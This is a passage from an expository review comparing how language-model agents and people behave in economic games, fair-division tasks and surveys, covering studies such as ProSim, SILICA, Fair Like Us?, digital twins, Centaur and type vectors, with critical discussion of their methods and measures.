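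The first study tested response match by adding a policy to each situation. Fines and other compulsory rules raised willingness to help most consistently across the models. Rewards were highly effective with people but had mixed effects on models, and even GPT-4o and DeepSeek responded to them less than people did. But someone who helps in order to avoid a fine or earn a voucher isn't showing more concern for others.

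In the punishment study, only the two GPT models behaved much like people, though both punished the most unequal splits more often than people did. The instructions reproduced in the earlier version said that 15 dollars might be a fair share and that other splits were "not absolutely fair". They also asked for an emotion rating before each decision. People saw the same instructions, but wording can affect people and models differently. In the very similar experiment by Wu and colleagues, asking about feelings first increased punishment more in most models than in people.

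The third study had no human participants. Agents read that they had been treated unfairly. When a poor agent had to donate as much as rich ones, willingness to help fell by 19–23%. When a volunteer went unpaid while another received an allowance, it fell by 25–32%. The researchers then put 104 GPT-4o agents in a network, exposed a fifth of them to unfair treatment, and let a tenth of the connections carry messages in each round. By round ten, most agents reported feeling more unfairly treated, and willingness to help had declined across the network.

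The simulation's rules make this result likely, though Zhou and colleagues call it social contagion. According to the earlier version, an agent connected to an affected one read that close teammates had "refused" to help again after unfair treatment. If the agent became less willing to help and felt more unfairly treated, it began to spread the message. In a well-mixed group with this many connections, the message would reach half the agents in about nine rounds even if only one in four contacts led an agent to spread it. A comparison run in which the teammates stopped helping because they had moved away would show how much the unfairness mattered.

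### Do the two projects disagree?

SILICA and ProSim mostly test different things. In SILICA, Bin Tareaf compared the size of agents' gifts and contributions with human averages and followed them over ten rounds. In ProSim, Zhou and colleagues compared agents' stated willingness to help, and their separate judgements about other people's money, with people's. An agent could rank six kinds of help as people do and still fail to cut its contributions when others free-ride.

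ProSim and SILICA both used Qwen2.5 7B and closely related 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and their results for these models are fairly consistent. In ProSim, these models didn't punish as people did, and in SILICA they didn't reproduce the decline in contributions. ProSim's best results came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which SILICA didn't include.

The two projects conflict over how far the agents can represent human groups. Zhou and colleagues draw conclusions from their third study about how unfair policies erode helping in a society. Their human data cover only single decisions, whereas SILICA's models failed mainly in how their behaviour changed over time. GPT-4o may do better at this, but neither project tested it against people over repeated rounds. A direct test would put human volunteers through the 30-round network and compare how quickly they and the agents become less willing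 to help.

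## Judging one's own share: fair division of goods

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave models exactly the questions that each of 150 people had answered, in the same order, which researchers have rarely done. Each subject played one of four pirates who had divided ten items of treasure, and either said whether their own share was acceptable or decided whether to swap it for another pirate's. Most of the models needed a better share than people did before they called it acceptable. But they almost never made a swap that helped another pirate and left themselves worse off, which people sometimes did.

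The human answers came from an online experiment reported in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025). Each participant earned one dollar whatever they chose, and the other pirates were fictional, so the people, like the models, gave up no money by choosing generously.

### Five tests of a fair share

In one question, you value the whole treasure at 241 dollars. You receive a jacket and a rum barrel, which together are worth 58 dollars to you, and you value the other three pirates' bundles at 17, 73 and 93 dollars. The table shows whether your share meets five criteria from the theory of fair division.

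| Criterion | What your share must satisfy | Your 58 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | No other bundle is worth more to you | Fails, since two are |
| Proportional | It is worth at least a quarter of the total | Fails, since a quarter is 60.25 |
| Envy-free up to one item | You would envy nobody if you ignored one item in each other bundle | Passes: without their best items, 73 falls to 25 and 93 to 53 |
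| Proportional up to one item | One more item would bring you to a quarter | Passes: a silver brick would add 48 |
| Maximin share | It is worth at least what you could guarantee by making four piles and taking the worst | Passes: the best you could guarantee is 57 |

A division meets a criterion only if all four shares meet it, each judged by its owner's values. An envy-free division is always proportional, because if no bundle is worth more to you than your own, yours must be worth at least a quarter of the total. The weaker criteria are useful because an envy-free division may not exist when goods can't be split. If two people have one diamond to divide, whoever goes without it will envy the other.

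The researchers built each division to meet a particular criterion, and added some shares just below the maximin share and others worth at least half the treasure. The experiment had five versions, with 30 people in each. Some subjects saw only their own bundle, while others saw all four, sometimes with the bundles' value to the other pirates.

### How often the models agreed with people

Han and colleagues paired each person with a run of the model that answered the same ten questions and could see its own earlier answers. The last four columns show how often each subject judged a share fair. Declining to swap a share counts as judging it fair.

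| Subject | Agreement with paired person | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Envy-free up to one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 81% | 66% | 46% | 39% |
| Phi-4 14B | 67% | 97% | 64% | 19% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | 63% | 82% | 58% | 42% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 94% | 55% | 7% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 100% | 47% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 96% | 48% | 0% | 5% |
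| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 74% | 41% | 12% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 94% | 53% | 10% | 12% |

Larger models and reasoning models did not match people more closely. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, agreed with people most often, and the full DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion, agreed least often.

Even 67% agreement is better than it sounds, because people disagreed with one another. About four people answered each distinct question. If three accepted a share and one refused it, a model that always gave the same answer to that question could match at most 75% of them. Agreement with people was highest for very small and very large shares, partly because nearly everyone gave the same answer to those.

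### What the stricter standard measures

The human figure of 46% for maximin shares averages two very different responses. Han and colleagues estimate that people called such a share acceptable 61% to 87% of the time, depending on what else they saw, but kept it only 4% to 8% of the time when they could swap. The models seldom kept it either, so most of the difference in strictness between people and models comes from the questions about acceptability.

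The difference between people and some models is clearest when subjects saw only their own bundle. People accepted 85% of proportional shares and 78% of shares that were proportional only up to one item. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 100% and 2%, and Phi-4 accepted 100% and 3%. These two models seem to use a cutoff of exactly a quarter, much as the agents in the punishment experiment by Wu and colleagues reacted sharply to a 16:14 split. Checking for a quarter was also the most common approach to these questions in the three models whose written reasoning Han and colleagues examined.

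But a subject can insist on a quarter without caring whether others get theirs. One human participant commented that an acceptable share "doesn't necessarily mean that it was fair for the whole crew". A subject who refuses 58 dollars because a quarter is 60.25 may be applying a principle of fairness, or may just want more.

A persona helped to separate the two in one model. When told that it was generous, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 35% of maximin shares instead of none, while its acceptance of shares worth over half the treasure fell from 100% to 37%. People hardly ever rejected shares that large. Han and colleagues stress that personas had no consistent effect across models and criteria, but these two changes make sense together, since a generous pirate should be content with less and uncomfortable with too much.

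### Swaps that help or harm another pirate

In one version, subjects could see how each swap would affect the other pirate. The table shows how often they made each kind of swap when it was available.

| Subject | Gains at the other's expense | Both gain | Loses to help the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 48% | 17% |
| Phi-4 14B | 99% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 85% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99% | 85% | 0% |
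| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 83% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | 79% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 80% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 85% | 0% |

Self-interest can explain why a model seems both stricter about fairness and less generous. A selfish pirate swaps whenever somebody else has a better bundle and is satisfied otherwise, which matches the test for envy. Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra fit this description almost perfectly. Always taking the most valuable bundle could explain even their 85% for swaps in which both pirates gain, because some questions also offered a better swap at somebody else's expense.

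DeepSeek-R1 behaved differently, turning down about two thirds of the swaps that would have harmed another pirate, while people turned down 28%. Concern for the other pirate may explain these refusals better than leniency about its own share. Han and colleagues count each refusal as a judgement that the share is fair, which makes DeepSeek-R1 look less strict when it can see the other pirates' values. Measured by refusals of harmful swaps, it showed more concern for others than people did, although it never gave up any of its own value to help them.

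The human figure of 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 7 swaps out of a possible 41. If the answers were independent, the true rate could be from about 9% to 31%. In a version that hid the other pirates' values, people swapped for a bundle worth less to themselves in only 8 of 289 possible cases (3%). That suggests careless clicking was rare, but people found the screens showing everyone's values harder to work through and may have made more mistakes there. Counting how often they made swaps that hurt both pirates would show how common such mistakes were.

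### Why training on human answers removed the disagreement

Han and colleagues also trained Phi-4 and Gemma 3 further on 1,190 of the human answers, then tested them on 310 answers to different questions. Phi-4's agreement with the human answers rose from 46% to 73%, while Gemma's fell from 56% to 50%. On the two kinds of swap question, Gemma's agreement dropped by more than 40 percentage points.

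Phi-4 improved mostly by imitating the most common answer. When all the bundles were visible and the question was whether its share was acceptable, its answers went from mostly no before training to always yes afterward.

Han and colleagues conclude that the existing human data are too few to teach a model people's standards of fairness. The method also made uniform answers more likely. The training examples included nothing about the person who had answered, not even their earlier answers, so the model couldn't learn why one person accepted a share that another refused.

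Scoring by agreement adds to the problem because, like Mei and colleagues' test, it rewards common answers. If 75% of people accept a certain share, a model that always accepts it matches 75% of them, while one that accepts it at random 75% of the time matches 62.5% on average (0.75² + 0.25²). Han and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so even if Phi-4 had learned the 75:25 split perfectly, it would always have answered yes. Its probabilities for yes and no would show whether it had learned anything about the split.

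### Dividing goods for other people

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 a different role. The models had to find a fair division for other people, using ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to human participants in a 2007 study. In one problem, an outsider divides four items among three people who value them differently. These were the most popular human answers:

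| Value of the bundles to their three owners | Share of people choosing it |
|---|---|
| 45 / 45 / 45 | 33% |
| 48 / 60 / 52 | 28% |
| 48 / 40 / 52 | 18% |
| 48 / 20 / 97 | 8% |

Slightly more people chose the first division, which is equal, than the second, even though the second is better for everyone. This is a strong form of inequality aversion, although the people choosing gave up nothing themselves. GPT-4o chose the equal division once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did.

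The pattern held across the ten problems. The columns below overlap because a division can satisfy more than one principle.

| Chooser | Smallest possible gap between people | Envy-free | Largest total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 41% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 51% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 26% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 39% | 17% |

People chose equality far more often than the models did, and every model chose the largest total more often than people did. The difference between people and models was less clear for envy-freeness.

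Some models may have favoured equality but failed to find an equal division. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a short menu of divisions for five problems, GPT-4o chose a perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each problem, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time overall. Llama and Gemini still did so less than 2% of the time. Without a menu, GPT-4o found an equal division in only about 17% of attempts, even when told to care about equality. For GPT-4o and Claude, the gap between models and people therefore reflects difficulty finding equal divisions more than a difference in principles. The human participants had no menu, so it's unclear whether these two models would favour equality more than people do under the same conditions.

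A larger experiment without human participants also found that models favoured a high total value. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide goods "fairly" in thousands of randomly generated problems. The models averaged 92% to 94% of the largest possible total, but only 17% to 36% on a scale where 100% means envy-free up to one item. A standard fair-division algorithm scored 100% on that scale and still achieved 86% of the largest possible total. However, Cookson and colleagues had told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. Giving each item to whoever values it most is easy to do without written reasoning, and it produces the largest total.

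### Outsiders and owners

Judging a division as an outsider measures something different from judging one's own share. An outsider who wants an envy-free division has to consider whether anybody would envy anybody else, while a pirate who asks only "do I envy anyone?" can ignore the others' feelings. The outsider's choice shows an idea of fairness unaffected by self-interest, as the observers' votes did in Durante and Putterman's tax experiment, but it can't show how much the outsider would sacrifice for that idea.

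Being a recipient may make little difference to how people divide goods. Herreiner and Puppe included a near-copy of the four-item problem in which the person choosing was also one of the three recipients. The equal division got 30% of these choices, compared with 33% of outsiders' choices, and the two sets of answers didn't differ significantly overall.

The models' answers changed much more, and not always in their own favour. As an outsider, Claude usually chose the 48 / 60 / 52 division. As the recipient who could have had 60, it usually threw away an item worth 20 to it and at most 4 to anyone else, leaving itself with 40. Gemini, as a different recipient, most often took a bundle worth 97 and left someone else with 20.

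Claude's sacrifice looks very different from the swaps in the pirate experiment, where most models took the best bundle they could get. The two studies used different models and also asked different questions. Hosseini and Khanna asked for a fair division, whereas Han and colleagues asked the pirates whether they would *like* to swap. The models whose reasoning Han and colleagues examined usually discussed their own payoff when asked about swapping, and more often discussed a fair standard when asked about acceptability.

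A direct test would show one model the same four bundles in two roles. As an outsider, it would decide whether two pirates should swap, and as one of those pirates, it would decide whether to make the swap. If it approved swaps that left one pirate worse off but refused them when it was that pirate, the difference would measure its self-interest.

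## Agents modelled on real people and models trained on human choices

The Zurich personas summed up a student's voting interests in a few phrases, and Han and colleagues had only 1,190 human answers to teach Phi-4 people's standards of fair division. Other researchers have used far more data, either giving an agent hours of information about one person or training a model on as many as ten million human choices.

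### Two hours of interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, modelled agents on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. The participants then filled in surveys and played a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and both roles of a trust game for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure how consistent each person's answers and choices were.

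The researchers then gave a language model different parts of this information and told it to imitate the person. They first used GPT-4o, but the results below come from a revised version that used Claude Opus 5.5. The survey column covers 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The last column is the average distance between the predicted and real choices, as a share of the possible range.

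| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the five games |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer (survey) or average choice (games) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

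People matched their own earlier survey answers only 79.5% of the time, so it would be unfair to expect 100% from an agent. Dividing an agent's accuracy by this figure gives 87% for the interview agents and 92% for those that also had survey answers. (Park and colleagues originally reported 85% for the interview agents.)

These scaled figures make the agents look better than they are, because always giving the sample's most common answer would score 75%. By a stricter measure, agents given the interview closed half of the gap between that score and people's own consistency. Agents given both the interview and survey answers closed two thirds of it, and agents given demographic facts closed only 5%.

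None of this information helped in the games. An error of 0.28 is like predicting a gift of 5 dollars out of 10 from someone who gives 2.20. The differences between the agents were not statistically significant, and no agent clearly beat guessing the average choice. Park and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to Claude's tendency to choose whatever earned the most money, which the interviews did not reduce. Most of the older chatbots instead gave more than people do in dictator games, though they usually played as themselves rather than imitating a particular person.

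When the researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B on other participants' choices in these games, its average error fell to 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer and now contributed too much. Giving everyone the most common answer can score well on this measure, as it did when Han and colleagues measured agreement, so Qwen's lower error is not evidence that it learned which participants are generous.

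The interviews probably helped with the survey because the two covered similar topics. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Few people telling their life story would mention how much of 10 dollars they would give to a stranger. Park and colleagues also suggest that interviews show the values people express, but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding hypothetical choices about dividing money. That seems promising, since Fehr and colleagues derived their three Swiss types from choices about dividing money, and the types predicted people's decisions in further choices.

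### Digital twins in unfamiliar studies

In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) found much smaller benefits from personal information, even outside economic games. They ran 19 new studies, some with unpublished material, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. GPT-4.1 read each person's earlier answers and acted as that person's *digital twin*.

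The researchers scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin was off by a sixth of the range and scored 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between twins and people for each of 164 outcomes.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
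| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

More information barely raised the twins' accuracy, but it did raise the correlation between their answers and people's own. Suppose two people rate themselves 2 and 4 on a scale. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are each off by one point, as are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. The twins were somewhat better at ordering people than at predicting each person's answer, but they were still not very good at it, since a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

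The earlier answers may not contain much more information than this. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction program on up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29.

The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and they expressed more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They also seemed to favour socially desirable answers, and their correlation with people was lower on questions where such answers were tempting. These are opinions given with no money at stake, so they don't show that a twin would give more money away. The twins' more trusting answers could still distort a simulated trust game, because a first mover who expects repayment has more reason to send money.

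Personal information helped Park and colleagues' agents more in the survey, probably because the questions were closer to what the agents already knew. A person's views on several political questions predict their view on another well, but predict their opinion of a hiring algorithm less well. The two teams also used different models and measures. In both the economic games and the 19 new studies, agents given hours of personal information were about as accurate as agents given a few demographic facts.

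### Centaur

A model can also learn from what people do instead of how they describe themselves. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each person's session as text, with the instructions followed by every choice in order. They kept the original model fixed and added new parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, which they adjusted to make people's actual choices more probable.

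To test Centaur, they held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment and looked at the probability it gave to each choice those people made. Its average score was equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64%. The figure was 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for psychologists' specialised models. (These are geometric averages, which penalise confident mistakes heavily.)

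Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments that were not in its training data. One experiment replaced the spaceships in a familiar learning task with magic carpets, another had people learn which of three options gave the highest rewards, and a third tested logical reasoning. Nobody else gained or lost from a participant's answers in any of these experiments.

Two of the six further tests involved other people. One used moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and the other used economic games. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur captured human behavior in both. But people who judge the car dilemmas give up nothing themselves, and in repeated games a model can score well by predicting someone's next move from their earlier ones. A player who has cooperated for five rounds will probably cooperate again, and a model can predict this without representing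 how much the player cares about the other person.

Another test used economic games to measure expectations about others, not concern for them. Participants predicted what another player, either a person or an artificial agent, would do. Centaur was right about people 64% of the time and about the artificial agent 35% of the time. Human participants had also found the artificial agent harder to predict.

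Generating a whole session is harder than predicting the next choice in a real one, because the model has to continue from its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues tried this with three tasks. In one, Centaur's average score was statistically equivalent to people's. In another, it reproduced a population in which some people planned ahead, some repeated choices that had been rewarded, and others did a bit of both. Most models fail to match the human distribution of behaviour in dictator games, but none of the three tasks involved dividing money. The training data mainly cover learning and individual decisions, and the researchers plan to add economic games and information about individual differences.

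An outside test was less favourable to Centaur, as Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins did worse when run on it instead of GPT. They mention several possible reasons, including the older Llama model that Centaur is built on, the format of their prompts, and questions too unlike the training data. Centaur is meant to work in any experiment that someone can describe in words, so none of these would excuse its poorer performance, but Peng and colleagues did not investigate the causes thoroughly.

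Another objection is that a model with billions of parameters can predict choices without explaining them. Binz and colleagues accept that Centaur has not yet been turned into a theory, but they used it to improve a simple rule in an experiment on choosing between two products. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, then revised the rule until it fitted about as well as Centaur. With enough data from economic games, the same method could show where a formula such as Fehr and Schmidt's goes wrong.

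### Traits scored from 1 to 5

Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, describe a person with a short list of trait scores, called a *type vector*, instead of a long record. They put these scores, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", into a prompt for GPT-4.1. The five traits were altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Each had five possible scores, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 types. The researchers compared the model's choices with those of 78,657 people in ten game roles on MobLab, the classroom platform that also supplied Mei and colleagues' data.

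They compared distributions of choices using the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the average amount one would have to move the choices in one distribution to turn it into the other. If half of the people give nothing and half give 50 dollars, a model that always gives 25 dollars matches their average but is 25 dollars away by this measure.

For each game, the researchers mixed the types in the proportions that best fitted the human choices. Without a type, GPT-4.1 made only one or two different choices in most games. Mixtures based on three traits came close to the human distribution in most games. The best three traits were risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust, which did not include altruism or fairness.

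But a mixture can fit a distribution without capturing anyone's motives. If one type gives nothing, another gives 10 dollars and another gives 50, a researcher can reproduce the human distribution by weighting each type by the share of people who gave that amount, whatever the types are called. Jackson and colleagues warn against reading the trait names literally, although the names do have sensible effects. For example, raising the altruism score changed behaviour in the dictator and public goods games but had little effect in a gamble that involved nobody else.

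Matching an individual is harder, because one type has to fit all of that person's games. For 448 of the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, even the closest type's choices differed from the person's by more than 10% of the possible range, on average. A close fit for the others is not very surprising, because the researchers had up to 3,125 types to choose from and sometimes only five choices to match. Even a score for an irrelevant trait, such as how much milk someone takes in their coffee, improved the match by making the model's choices vary, though combinations of the economic traits improved it more.

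A better test used each person's other games to assign them a type, then used that type to predict their choice in a game left out. The average error was 1.11 times that of a conventional program trained on other people's choices in that game. Using a randomly drawn person's choice as the prediction gave an error 1.43 times the program's.

A random draw is a weak baseline. If people's choices were spread evenly over the range, always guessing the middle would have three quarters of the error of a random draw, or about 1.07 on the same scale. That is slightly better than the types did, without using any information about the person. Jackson and colleagues also picked the best number of traits for each game after seeing the errors. It is therefore unclear how well a person's type predicts what they will do in a new game.

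### Models that return probabilities

In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for variety in *decision models*. These systems read a situation and a list of options and return a probability for each option, without writing an answer. The researchers compared ten decision models with eight language models, using MobLab data from the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games and from a gamble. They divided the possible choices in each game into ten ranges of equal width.

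The four leading decision models had a smaller average Wasserstein distance from people than the language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons. On Mei and colleagues' test, however, every language model scored higher than all four decision models, and several scored higher than people did. The two results are consistent because that test gives higher scores to common answers, which the language models gave repeatedly.

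Some of the decision models' variety may just be uncertainty. Spreading the probability evenly over all ten ranges gives a fairly small distance from people, and no decision model outside the leading four did significantly better than this even spread. Another of Saxena and colleagues' tests suggests that the leading models' probabilities contain real information. Applicants for a call-centre job had chosen between ordinary and flexible hours at different rates of pay. As the pay for flexible hours rose, the share of people choosing them grew gradually, and so did the leading decision models' probabilities, while the language models switched abruptly. But the human results were public before developers trained either kind of model, so both kinds may have learned from them.

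A simulation needs to reproduce lasting differences between people as well as the right probabilities. Suppose a decision model gives a 30% chance of contributing nothing to a public good, and a simulation draws each player's choice independently in every round. After five rounds, only about 0.2% of players would have free-ridden every time (0.3⁵). The simulation could match the human distribution in each round and still leave out the persistent free-riders who seem to drive human contributions down. Giving each player a lasting type would help if the types were based on good evidence about people.

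### Training towards a chosen preference

In all these projects, the aim is to make a model choose as people do. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, instead trained GPT-4o to follow a preference that they had picked. They calculated the best moves in simple games for two imaginary characters and trained a separate version of the model on each character's moves and reasoning. *Homo economicus* maximises its own payoff. *Homo moralis* also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The usual formula for *homo moralis*, from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, is

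$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

where $\pi(x,y)$ is the player's own payoff from doing *x* when the other player does *y*. Kappa, between 0 and 1, is the weight on what the player would earn if both did *x*.

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators earn 7 each, two defectors earn 3 each, and a lone defector earns 10 while a lone cooperator earns nothing. If the other player is going to defect, *homo moralis* values cooperating at 7κ and defecting at 3, so it cooperates if κ is above 3/7. If the other player is going to cooperate, it values cooperating at 7 and defecting at 10 − 7κ, which gives the same threshold. A player with a κ of one half therefore cooperates even with someone they know will defect, whereas a conditional cooperator would defect. The formula contains only the player's own payoffs, so strictly speaking it describes a principle about how to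 act rather than an other-regarding preference.

Before training, GPT-4o cooperated too readily and responded little to incentives. Afterwards, the selfish and moral versions behaved more consistently with their assigned preferences in the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game. The training also affected other decisions. Both versions answered that a self-driving car should save as many lives as possible, but the selfish version's answers showed less willingness to buy such a car when its own family might be the passengers. The moral version's answer didn't depend on who was in the car.

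In a test where two firms set prices, the moral version charged less than the selfish version when the prompt emphasised competition. The selfish version charged the price at which neither firm could gain by changing its own. The moral version's formula predicts a higher price than that, because it is based on what would happen if both firms made the same choice, and each firm would earn most if both charged a high price. The training may have taught the model a looser idea of morality, perhaps one that includes the customers.

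Lu and colleagues say that, unlike Centaur, their agents are meant to have consistent preferences rather than imitate people. A thousand copies of either version would be a population with a single preference, whereas people differ from one another and even from themselves two weeks earlier. Mixing two kinds of agent would not be enough to reproduce this variation. If half of the agents kept everything and half split the money equally, the average dictator would give 25%, close to the average for Mei and colleagues' students, but many people give amounts other than nothing or half. To reproduce those gifts, a researcher would need to know how many people hold each preference, how strongly they hold it, and how it changes from one game to the next. A utility function can describe each of these preferences, but researchers need data on human choices to learn how common each one is.
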